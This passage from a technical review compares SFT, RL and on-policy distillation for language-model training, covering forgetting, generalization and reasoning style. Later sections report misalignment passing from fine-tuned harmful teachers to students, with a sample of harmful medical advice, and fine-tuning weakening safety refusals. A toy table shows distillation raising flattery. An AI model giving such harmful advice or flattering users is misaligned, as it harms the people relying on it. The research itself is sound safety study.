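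The retuned results show that off-policy data need not cause severe forgetting. They are weaker evidence that SFT and RL are equally good, because Joshi and colleagues chose the SFT settings with retention in mind and ran GRPO with only one configuration per case. In their wider comparison with on-policy self-distillation, SFT taught the new task without serious damage over a narrower range of learning rates. It also did worse on legal questions, gaining 23.3 points and losing 9.9, while the on-policy method gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. On-policy training may be safer mainly because it tolerates careless tuning and demanding tasks better. The reruns did not include Self-SFT or Iterative-SFT, so better settings might also close the gap between fixed and refreshed samples.

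## Generalization to tasks outside the training set

A model that keeps its old skills may still be unable to use a new one when the task changes. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, made the best-known case that RL overcomes this problem and SFT does not. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads text and images, on two tasks and tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use left and right in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

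After an initial round of SFT, the researchers continued with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of compute for each. The table shows the percentages of card hands solved and navigation steps taken correctly under the new rules.

| Task under the new rule | Before (%) | After more SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
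| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Most of the gap arises because SFT removed the starting model's ability to navigate with left and right, so this test measures forgetting as much as generalization. When RL started from a model that SFT had already overfitted to compass directions, accuracy under the new rule did not recover.

Changing the images tests transfer better, because the rules stay the same. After training on black cards, RL raised the success rate on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. On navigation routes in other cities, RL raised the score from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. The navigation test had only 18 routes, and these scores correspond to 3, 14 and 2 routes, so SFT's decline may reflect a single route.

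These results cannot show whether the reward or the samples helped, because SFT and RL differed in both. SFT used an expert's correct responses. RL used the model's own attempts, with up to five tries per hand, a checker's message after each failure, and a graded reward. With the same amount of compute, allowing more tries per hand increased RL's improvement in the new-rule card score from 0.48 points with one try to 5.99 points with ten.

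Chu and colleagues also ran SFT on flawed attempts that included the checker's messages. The trained model still failed under the new rule, and they concluded that SFT itself, not its data, caused the failure. But these data, like the expert responses, contained only one rule.

### Fixed prompts

When training uses only one rule, a model that has memorized the rule gives the same answers as one that reads it in the prompt. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SFT models stop reading the rule. The paper reproduced the card-game failure and found a similar one in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. It then used fake versions of the tasks, in which the prompt stated a new rule but the scorer still applied the old one. The SFT models mostly did about as well on these as on the training task, so they were solving the problems while ignoring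 the stated rule.

To address this, the researchers varied the rule during training. For Sokoban, they replaced the four action names with random words, which the prompt redefined for each example. For the card task, they used several sets of card values. Models trained with SFT on this data did far better under rules they had never seen, and their performance on the original task changed little. The source of the responses and the training signal stayed the same, so this part of SFT's failure came from the training prompts.

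Harder puzzles also required demonstrations with written reasoning. Adding these to the varied prompts let SFT match or beat the RL baselines. However, the reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained with RL on the same tasks, so the SFT data depended on a reward even though SFT itself didn't use one.

### SFT on an RL-trained model's answers

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, studied this indirect route more systematically. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks in other areas, such as science, planning and common sense. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, they varied the number of answers and which model generated them, using either the RL-trained model or Qwen3-14B, a larger model.

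| Author of the SFT answers | One correct answer per problem | About eight answers per problem |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Answers from Qwen3-14B made up 30% of the best mixture for the small dataset and 10% for the large one. With enough data from the RL-trained model, SFT matched RL. The mixture's lead of 0.6 points over RL is too small to show that SFT did better, since each score has a standard error of about 0.4 and Hou and colleagues trained each version only once. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, RL scored 42.5, SFT on the RL-trained model's answers 42.1, and the best mixture 42.6.

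In the grid of authors and signals, the small datasets belong in the informative column because a checker kept only correct answers. The large datasets belong in the empty column because each contained 39,623 correct answers and 98,641 wrong ones, and SFT gave them all the same weight. Qwen3-14B's answers belong in the "someone else" row. The RL-trained model's answers fall between the two rows because they are off-policy for the untrained model, but a later version of the same model wrote them.

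The large datasets therefore have the same signal and the same numbers of right and wrong answers, but different models wrote the answers. Training on the RL-trained model's answers gave a score 7 points higher. Correctness mattered surprisingly little, since replacing about 10,000 of the wrong answers with correct ones left the score almost unchanged, at 43.4. A Qwen3-32B judge rated the reasoning in 91% of sampled wrong answers as correct or mostly correct, which may be why the wrong answers did no harm.

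The reward still mattered, because the better training answers came from a model trained with RL. The results show that a fresh copy of the model can learn most of what RL taught by training on those answers, as in the forgetting experiments, where SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs nearly matched RL. There is no comparison with SFT on the untrained model's answers, which would show how much the fresh copy could learn from its own samples without any earlier RL.

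Answer format may also explain part of the measured gap. MMLU-Pro benchmark questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. The untrained model scored 9.2% and the RL-trained model scored 45.7%. The model trained with SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%. This is so far below chance that the model probably often failed to give its choice in a form the scorer could read. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for nearly three-quarters of RL's lead over SFT on single answers from the RL-trained model.

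Larger datasets improved transfer because they contained more distinct answers, not because they allowed more training steps. When Hou and colleagues repeated a smaller set of answers to use the same amount of compute, transfer was worse. They attribute the benefit to rare solution methods. An automatic labeler found 138 methods in the answers. One answer per problem covered 101 of them, and eight answers per problem covered 132. When answers that used the rare methods were removed from the training data, the trained model applied such methods to MMLU-Pro questions 455 times, down from 550, and the number of correct answers that used them fell from 108 to 40. This supports the idea that the methods in the data affect which methods the model uses, though overall accuracy would be the more direct test.

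SFT also transferred better when the dataset left out problems that the model had never solved during RL, which GRPO skips automatically. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering SFT data to close the gap with RL in vision-language models. According to Hou and colleagues, it attributes part of RL's advantage to an implicit preference for problems of medium difficulty.

### Expert solutions in the student's own words

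If the RL-trained model's answers work well because they resemble the student's own, rewriting an expert's answers to resemble the student's should give the same benefit. Karan, Chen and Du (2026) did this rewriting without RL in *Finetuning with Sampling*. Their target is the nearest correct policy, which is the student's distribution restricted to correct solutions. Sampling from the student and keeping the correct solutions can produce such data only when the student sometimes succeeds, so they start from the expert's solution.

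Their algorithm cuts the current solution at a random point and has the student write a new continuation with the expert's solution in its prompt. The exact method accepts each new version with a probability chosen so that, over many rounds, the texts follow the target distribution. To save computation, the researchers instead kept a new version whenever the student, without the expert's solution in its prompt, gave it a higher probability than the current one. This favors the student's most likely wordings, much as a low sampling temperature would, so the data are probably less varied than the target distribution. About 94% to 96% of the rewritten solutions remained correct.

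The table gives accuracy on held-out questions. "Earlier skills" is an average over five other benchmarks after the chemistry training. In on-policy self-distillation, a copy of the model, given the expert's solution, scores the student's own responses.

| Training | Chemistry, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (%) | Earlier skills (%) | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 59.7 | 31.5 |
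| SFT on expert solutions | 61.8 | 52.0 | 24.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 61.8 | 56.8 | 26.7 |
| GRPO | not reported | not reported | 45.7 |
| SFT on rewritten solutions | 66.0 | 58.6 | 49.5 |

In mathematics, SFT on the original solutions made the model worse, while SFT on the rewritten ones slightly outperformed GRPO. The gains transferred to grade-school word problems, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 78.2% with rewritten solutions and to 80.8% with GRPO. Karan and colleagues report a much larger lead over GRPO on MATH-500, but that comparison is unreliable because their training data probably include MATH-500 problems. They divided 9,254 problems from the MATH collection into training and test sets, and the official training set has only 7,500.

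The best evidence that the data must fit the student is that Qwen did worse when Karan and colleagues trained it on chemistry solutions rewritten for another model, OLMo 3. Its accuracy was 57.3%, below ordinary SFT and almost 9 points below SFT on solutions rewritten for Qwen. The two rewritten sets were about equally correct, so correctness cannot explain the gap between them. This result also counts against the idea that rewriting simply produces clearer explanations that would help any model.

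Self-distillation had a smaller advantage on chemistry with OLMo 3 and on medical questions with Qwen, where it scored about a point higher than SFT on rewritten solutions. *Towards On-Policy SFT* also realigns the training data with the model's distribution, and it attributes the generalization gap mainly to RL's use of on-policy data. It reports that its method generalizes about as well as DPO and SimPO, but those are offline methods, so the comparison does not show that realigned data can replace fresh sampling.

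### Which strategies carry over

Why should the fit between student and teacher affect tasks outside the training set? Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, analyze a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose training uses problems $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and let $c_i$ measure how much a new problem overlaps with $x_i$ in the model's internal features. Each strategy $z$ then receives a total score on the new problem:

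$$A_{\text{RL}}(z)=\sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{1}[z\text{ works on }x_i],\qquad A_{\text{SFT}}(z)=\sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{1}[z\text{ is demonstrated on }x_i].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. At the end of training, only the highest-scoring strategies remain. RL with a very small KL penalty keeps them in the same proportions to each other as in the base model.

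For example, suppose algebra and listing cases both work on every training problem, guessing from a pattern never does, and the teacher always uses algebra. On a new problem that resembles the training problems, the untrained model picks algebra 20% of the time, listing 30% and guessing 50%. If the model carries out each strategy perfectly, its accuracy depends on which one the new problem requires:

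| The new problem requires | Before training (%) | After RL (%) | After SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Listing cases | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Guessing from a pattern | 50 | 0 | 0 |

SFT does best when a new problem requires the teacher's strategy and fails completely when it requires another valid one. RL transfers more broadly because it rewards every strategy that works, including those a teacher would not have chosen, but it too suppresses strategies that never worked in training. Transfer therefore depends on both the reward, which determines which strategies the model keeps, and the model's own samples, which determine their proportions. Without the KL penalty, RL would keep only the valid strategies that the model used most at the start, as in the three-response example.

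The theory assumes fixed internal features and training problems that do not overlap. As a partial check, Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B's responses to 240 questions before and after RL on mathematics. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the responses after RL used a strategy absent from all 16 earlier responses to the same question. These strategies may have been available before RL, because a strategy used in 5% of responses would be absent from a sample of 16 about 44% of the time.

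Cheng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with SFT on mathematics solutions by Qwen3-32B. Gemma got worse on every task outside mathematics. Qwen improved on some knowledge and planning tasks, and it beat the RL-trained models on a set of graduate-level science questions. They argue that a Qwen student is a better match for a Qwen teacher. But Gemma was already instruction-tuned and Qwen was not, so Gemma may have had more to lose. The SFT learning rate was also 50 times the RL rate. At that SFT rate, Joshi and colleagues saw severe forgetting, which better settings largely removed. RL doesn't always transfer either. After RL on identical problems, one model improved and the other got worse on many outside tasks.

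### Learning another model's reasoning style

A mismatch between student and teacher can hurt the student's performance even on skills unrelated to the training text. In experiments from May 2026, researchers trained Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' replies to ordinary chat prompts. The students mostly kept their scores on instruction following and multiple-choice knowledge, but some did much worse on mathematics, especially on harder problems that need long reasoning. Removing the few mathematics questions from the chat data made no difference.

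The researchers tested four explanations. The simplest is that the student imitates a weaker teacher, but Qwen models also lost accuracy after training on replies by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models. A regression on the difference in ability between teacher and student predicted substantial losses even when the two were equally good.

The damage was only weakly related to how improbable the teacher's replies were under the student. Training on lists of three-digit numbers generated by the teacher did much less harm, even though the lists were even less probable than the replies. These results weigh against another possible explanation, that improbable text causes large, erratic updates.

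Training might instead act like random noise in the weights, which should hurt the model everywhere. To test this, the researchers trained the student on a mix of its own replies, labeled mode A, and the teacher's, labeled mode B. Afterwards, its math performance fell only on prompts labeled mode B, so the weights still contained the ability. When the researchers trained all of the weights instead of a small set of added weights, the Qwen models showed the same pattern, but Llama-70B got worse in both modes.

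The fourth explanation, that the student adopts a style in which it reasons poorly, fits best. Qwen models normally structure their mathematics with headings and typeset formulas. They stopped doing so after training on chat replies by Llama-8B, which rarely uses either. A little further training on chat replies that the student had written before its mathematics score fell usually restored most of the score, even though those replies contained nothing relevant to the tests. Beginning an answer with text from the original model also helped. Models that can reason before answering kept their ability when training covered only the answers, not the reasoning.

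In one test, the researchers put examples of the teacher's replies in the prompt during training, so that the student could attribute the style to the prompt, and removed them afterwards. This reduced the damage in Qwen-235B and DeepSeek, but reduced it less in Qwen-4B and Llama-70B. Examples from a different model never helped. RL on mathematics problems repaired the damage only sometimes, so it was less reliable than using a little of the student's own text.

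### Off-policy text by the same model

The same researchers also tested data that were off-policy but not off-model. They told each student to talk like a pirate, collected its replies, and trained it on them without the pirate instruction. The replies came from the student itself, but it would rarely write them under its normal prompt. Training on them caused little or no loss of performance, except in instruction following, where the test directly penalizes some features of pirate speech.

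Which model wrote the data may therefore matter more than whether the data match the current policy. Hou and colleagues' result also suggests this, since answers by a later version of the student transferred better than answers by another model. The pirate test supports the reasoning-style explanation only if a pirate voice doesn't change the order and form of the reasoning. That seems likely, but the researchers did not vary reasoning style while using the same model to write the data.

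Training a model on its own outputs does not always prevent forgetting. Self-SFT caused heavy forgetting in Llama-3.2-1B, though that model was much smaller than the ones in the pirate test and was trained on a narrow task instead of varied chat.

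## On-policy distillation, where a teacher replaces the reward

On-policy distillation keeps the student's own samples but replaces the outcome reward with a teacher model's score for every token. It differs from RL in the training signal, and from SFT on the teacher's responses mainly in which model generates the training text.

For language models, the method goes back to *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal et al., 2023). Thinking Machines extended that work in experiments in October 2025, and also cites DAGGER, a 2010 imitation-learning algorithm in which the teacher evaluates situations that the student has reached. On-policy distillation aims to fix a weakness of ordinary distillation. A student that trains only on the teacher's text never sees what follows a mistake the teacher would not make, so one early error can lead it further from anything it has practised.

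### One update, step by step

In the Thinking Machines version, each update has four steps:

1. The student writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the program records the log-probability of every token.
2. The teacher computes the log-probability it would have given each of those tokens after the same preceding text. It generates nothing, so this takes a single pass.
3. The program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's and uses the difference as the token's advantage.
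4. An ordinary policy-gradient step makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

For token $y_t$ of a response to prompt $x$, with teacher $\pi_T$, the advantage is

$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The average of $-A_t$ over the student's own tokens is the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher, so the update reduces that divergence. The update credits each token only with its own score. Thinking Machines also tried crediting tokens for their effect on later ones and saw no improvement.

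One of their examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because the ice melts. The student treated it as arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalized the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. An outcome reward would have given every token the same weight.

A teacher's scores also lead to a different endpoint from an outcome reward. If the reward is the log ratio between the teacher and the starting policy, and $\beta=1$, the tilted policy becomes

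$$\pi^\star\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})}=\pi_T .$$

The best attainable student is an exact copy of the teacher, which is also the endpoint of SFT on unlimited teacher text. On-policy sampling changes the course of training, and it can change the final student if that student cannot match the teacher exactly.

The three-response example shows the difference in route. Suppose the teacher nearly always gives response 3:

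| | Response 1 (wrong) | Response 2 (right) | Response 3 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Expected RL push | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| Expected push, on-policy distillation | −0.41 | +0.01 | +0.40 |
| Expected push, SFT on teacher's text | −0.55 | −0.25 | +0.80 |

On-policy distillation barely changes the probability of response 2 at first, while SFT lowers it immediately. Both end at the teacher's probability of 5%. If only response 3 flatters the user, both kinds of distillation raise the rate of flattery toward 90%, well above the earlier limit of 25% for RL with a KL penalty.

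### The cost of learning to reason

Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with SFT on another model's answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. On-policy distillation from Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size, then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps, or roughly 77,000 prompts. They extrapolated from the SFT trend and estimated that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On that estimate, distillation needs about a ninth of the compute if the SFT data already exist, and about a thirtieth if a teacher must generate them first.

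The Qwen team had reported a similar advantage for on-policy distillation over RL. Starting from a model at 55.0%, RL reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. Such comparisons favor distillation because they leave out the compute needed to train a teacher that already has the skill.

In a more controlled experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with RL, then distilled the resulting model into a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in under 10 gradient steps, whereas RL had taken 70. Both runs started from the same weights and trained on their own samples, so the speedup probably came from the teacher's token-level scores. A 0-or-1 reward carries at most one bit per response, regardless of length, while token-level scores carry more information as the response gets longer. Thinking Machines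 concludes that RL uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, and that copying that strategy takes little compute once a model has found it.

The student seems to learn strategy from the teacher's scores, not just answers. In another run, the student trained on a single calculus problem for 20 steps of 256 responses each and still came close to the teacher's AIME performance. With an outcome reward, a model trained repeatedly on one problem often memorizes its answer.

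### Restoring instruction following

On-policy distillation can also repair a model after other training has damaged it. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents to build an assistant that knew them. The model learned the facts but became worse at following instructions. Mixing in the model's own chat responses limited the damage, but no proportion prevented it. Thinking Machines then distilled the trained model on ordinary chat prompts, without any documents, using the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

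| Model | Questions about the documents (%) | Instruction following, IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| After training on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41 | 83 |

The distillation restored most of the lost instruction following, and the model kept its new knowledge. The teacher's behaviour was what the developers wanted back, so the choice of teacher explains much of the success. Thinking Machines do not report results for the same repair using SFT on the original model's chat responses after the document training, so their figures do not show how much on-policy sampling added.

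### A model as its own teacher

When no separate teacher is available, on-policy self-distillation uses the student model itself as the teacher and adds extra information, such as a worked solution, to the teacher's prompt. The rest of the algorithm is the same (slides, *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation*, 2026).

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gave the teacher an expert's response to each question and asked it to write its own. On a tool-use task, this raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 42% to 100% without any training. The prompted teacher was 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT on the same expert responses. If forgetting grows with distance from the original model, as *RL's Razor* argues, the prompted teacher is a safer target than the expert's text.

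They trained the model on three tasks separately and measured its average score on six unrelated benchmarks, which was 65.5% before training. "Repair" means distilling from the original model afterwards, a procedure from Thinking Machines. Each cell shows accuracy on the new task, then the average on the six benchmarks.

| New task | SFT (%) | SFT, then repair (%) | Self-distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
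| Chemistry | 66.2 / 53.4 | 66.0 / 60.2 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
| Tool use | 63.2 / 56.0 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
| Medicine | 35.5 / 60.2 | 35.6 / 62.6 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Self-distillation learned more and forgot almost nothing. But the SFT column probably overstates the harm of SFT, because Shenfeld and colleagues picked each method's settings only by accuracy on the new task. Joshi and colleagues had trouble reproducing these SFT losses.

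The most direct test of sampling held the teacher fixed. On the tool-use task, the researchers also trained students offline on the prompted teacher's responses, once with SFT and once by matching the teacher's token probabilities. Both methods did better than SFT on the expert's text but worse than on-policy training. So the better teacher and on-policy sampling each explain part of the gain, at least on the new task. The comparison did not cover forgetting.

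Self-distillation can also teach facts that the student could not have sampled. After training on articles about natural disasters from 2025, the model answered 98% of indirect questions about them correctly, compared with 80% after SFT. This is possible because the training loss compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each point in the student's response, so it adjusts the probabilities of even those tokens the student almost never writes.

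The method has limits that come from its teacher. A 3-billion-parameter model made poor use of the expert responses in its prompt, and self-distillation did worse than SFT. A teacher frozen at the start trained stably but soon lagged behind the student, while one that always matched the current student made training diverge. The researchers therefore used a moving average of the student's weights. Students also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, although their own prompts contained no text and the task did not call for such phrases.

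### When self-distillation causes forgetting

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Denser ≠ Better* that on-policy self-distillation can cause more forgetting than RL and sometimes destroys the model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. The self-distillation teacher was given a correct solution that the model had found earlier. The teacher's weights were either frozen or moved 5% of the way toward the student's at each update. The table shows average accuracy on ten benchmarks.

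| After training on | GRPO (%) | Self-distillation, frozen teacher (%) | Self-distillation, moving teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics | 64.5 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| Science | 66.9 | 67.0 | 55.3 |
| Tool use | 69.1 | 59.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding | 69.9 | 52.6 | 0.0 |

Training with the frozen teacher initially improved mathematics more than GRPO did. The mathematics stage raised the AIME score from 32.7% to 56.4% with the teacher, and to 44.7% with GRPO. The later decline reflected a failure to teach the current task as well as forgetting, since the tool-use stage lowered the tool-use score itself from 48.5% to 37.4%.

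With the moving teacher, the collapsed model endlessly repeated the formatting command that puts a final answer in a box. The mathematics and science prompts had required that command, but the tool-use prompts did not. Wang and colleagues describe a loop in which the student writes the command, the teacher (built from the student's weights) gives it a high probability, and the next update makes it even more common. Replacing the tool-use stage with coding avoided the general collapse, though tool-use scores still fell almost to zero.

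They also prove that self-distillation generally moves a policy further than its success rate requires. Among policies that succeed equally often, the one closest to the starting policy keeps that policy's relative probabilities among correct responses and among wrong ones. A teacher that has seen a solution usually changes these relative probabilities. The earlier teacher with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 is correct 95% of the time and is 1.76 nats from the student, while the nearest policy with the same accuracy is 0.70 nats away. The other 1.07 nats come from the extra probability the teacher gives response 3. On-policy sampling does not remove this excess distance, because the distance comes from the target.

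The experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem. Self-distillation ran at ten times GRPO's learning rate and used four times as many questions per step, so larger updates could explain part of the damage. Consistent with this, moving the weights halfway back toward their starting values after the mathematics stage raised a science score from 58.7% to 62.3% and lowered the AIME score by about 5 points. The failure also varied between models. Over the same four stages, OLMo-3-7B-Think went from 46.0% to 45.6% with self-distillation and from 46.0% to 59.9% with GRPO.

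The learning rate cannot by itself explain why the two papers disagree, because Shenfeld and colleagues searched a range that included the rate Wang and colleagues used. Long reasoning is a more likely cause. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that self-distillation degrades thinking models on long reasoning traces, because it penalizes self-correction and makes the model branch less often. A teacher that already has the solution rarely needs to correct a step or try another approach, but the student does. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* also describes a collapse of reasoning under this method. The collapse is not inevitable, since Shenfeld and colleagues raised OLMo-3-7B-Think's accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7% while its responses became only 9% shorter.

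### A misaligned teacher

If distillation copies the teacher's habits along with its skills, it could also copy misalignment. In their 2025 work on subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues showed that a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that loves owls comes to prefer owls, even though the numbers have nothing to do with owls. Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way. Those experiments used SFT, where the teacher's text is both the data and the training signal, so they could not show whether the trait was passed on through the data or through the signal.

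Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated them. Their dataset crosses three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), for 12 cells of 4,500 prompts each. Each prompt has a safe response and a harmful one. In one medical advice example, a user who feels well asks about stopping an antidepressant. The safe response recommends seeing a doctor first, and the harmful one says to simply stop.

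To make a teacher, the researchers fine-tuned an ordinary safety-trained model on the harmful responses from one cell. The student started as the same model without that fine-tuning. It then trained on 240 other prompts covering 29 subjects, in one of three ways:

- SFT on the teacher's responses.
- Off-policy distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's full next-token probabilities along the teacher's responses.
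- On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and the teacher only scores the tokens.

For the first two methods, a judge model rated every response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those above 60 on both. They tested each student on all 12 cells and counted a response as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses, averaged over teachers from all 12 cells.

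| | Qwen3-14B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | OLMo-3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.8 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Student, SFT | 27.1 | 29.8 | 26.3 |
| Student, on-policy distillation | 38.9 | 41.2 | 36.5 |
| Student, off-policy distillation | 39.7 | 39.9 | 36.0 |

On-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own training text, passed on about as much misalignment as off-policy distillation and clearly more than SFT. SFT probably transferred less because it uses only the tokens the teacher happened to write, while both kinds of distillation use the teacher's probabilities.

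The two distillation methods differ in their loss as well as in who writes the text. Askin and colleagues removed the difference in loss by running off-policy distillation on responses that the aligned student had written before training. With the same teacher and loss, transfer was about as strong as with the teacher's responses. For teachers misaligned on summarization, for example, the rates were 19.8% and 18.6% with Llama, and 20.6% and 20.5% with Qwen.

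The researchers tested whether on-policy distillation only amplifies harmful responses that the student occasionally writes. They had the judge model screen the student's responses before each update, which removed 15 to 20% of them. The final rates barely changed: 39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it for Llama, 37.6% and 36.8% for Qwen, and 33.8% and 34.4% for OLMo. The teacher's scores still reflect its preferences when the response is harmless. Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Making their outputs agree on almost any text then also pulls the student's weights toward the teacher's.

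Filtering may have missed some harmful content. A response rated 65 for alignment could still be slightly slanted, and the 240 prompts included personal questions, such as what to do about an unhappy marriage, that leave much more room for bad advice than mathematics problems do.

### Separating the teacher from the data

Askin and colleagues therefore repeated the training on mathematics problems, using Llama and teachers from four of the cells. The untrained student gave misaligned responses 6.7% of the time.

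| Training method | Varied prompts (%) | Mathematics prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5 | 31.8 |

The mathematics runs transferred far less misalignment, despite having 31 times as many prompts and twice as many training steps. The student's misalignment rate still more than tripled, even though the data gave almost no opportunity for harmful advice. Askin and colleagues suggest that a misaligned teacher and an aligned student would choose different tokens less often in mathematics, which leaves fewer chances for the teacher's scores to change the student.

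The data thus affect how much misalignment a student inherits. To find out what determines where the misalignment appears, the researchers ran off-policy distillation with Qwen3-14B, using one misaligned model to write the responses and another to supply the token probabilities. One model's misalignment came from medical tutoring and the other's from sports summarization. The columns show the student's rate of misaligned responses on four of the cells.

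| Teacher / author of the responses | Medical tutoring (%) | Sports summarization (%) | Medical advice (%) | Finance tutoring (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring / medical tutoring | 65.2 | 25.8 | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| Medical tutoring / sports summarization | 61.5 | 26.5 | 76.0 | 42.8 |
| Sports summarization / medical tutoring | 5.0 | 19.5 | 20.8 | 5.8 |
| Sports summarization / sports summarization | 8.5 | 24.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 |

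The pattern of misalignment changed completely with a different teacher, but hardly at all when a different model wrote the responses. In general, students misbehaved on the kind of request on which their teacher had learned to misbehave, and the subject mattered less. Other pairs of cells gave similar results, as did Llama. All the models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each student also started from the same weights as its teacher, so the rates of misalignment could be lower when a developer distills from an unrelated model.

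The most extreme swap paired an aligned teacher with harmful text. The researchers retrained misaligned students on 800 of the harmful responses that had made them misaligned, but this time trained them to match an aligned teacher's token probabilities. The share of misaligned responses fell from 75.3% to 3.3% for Llama and from 70.1% to 0.4% for Qwen. SFT on the same 800 responses would have reinforced the harmful behaviour, because SFT trains the student to reproduce the text.

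## Whether refusals survive further training

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and they or their customers often train them further for other purposes. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that SFT on harmless data can unintentionally weaken these refusals. Researchers have since asked whether RL avoids this, and whether refusals last longer when a model learns them from its own samples.

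### Harmful requests after mathematics training

Cho and colleagues compared models before and after training on reasoning tasks. Six models were trained with RLVR on mathematics or code, and two with SFT on mathematics. Each model answered 1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails collection and 418 from four smaller test sets, which covered hate speech, polarizing topics, physical danger and other harms. A classifier judged whether each response was harmful. On average, SFT raised the share of harmful responses by about 25 percentage points, while RLVR lowered it by 3.

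The RLVR average hides a small loss. Two of the six models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had few refusals to lose: before RLVR, it responded harmfully to 62.6% of the BeaverTails prompts. Its rate fell to 52.6% in one run and 38.0% in the other, and these two drops account for the average improvement. In the other four models, the BeaverTails rate rose by between 0.6 and 5.8 points. The largest rise occurred in the only RLVR model that shares its starting point with the SFT models:

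| Model | Harmful responses, BeaverTails (%) | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9 | 81.6 | 13.3 |
| After RLVR | 15.7 | 82.2 | 16.7 |
| After SFT (OpenThinker-32B) | 27.5 | 93.2 | 60.0 |
| After SFT (s1.1-32B) | 50.3 | 91.6 | 53.3 |

RLVR weakened refusals less than SFT here, but it also taught the model very little mathematics. The SFT models learned from long reasoning traces that another model had written, and they trained on different problems from the RLVR model. The runs therefore differed in who wrote the text, the prompts, the style of reasoning and the amount learned, as well as in the training signal, so this comparison cannot show which of these weakened the refusals.

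### What the independence theorem covers

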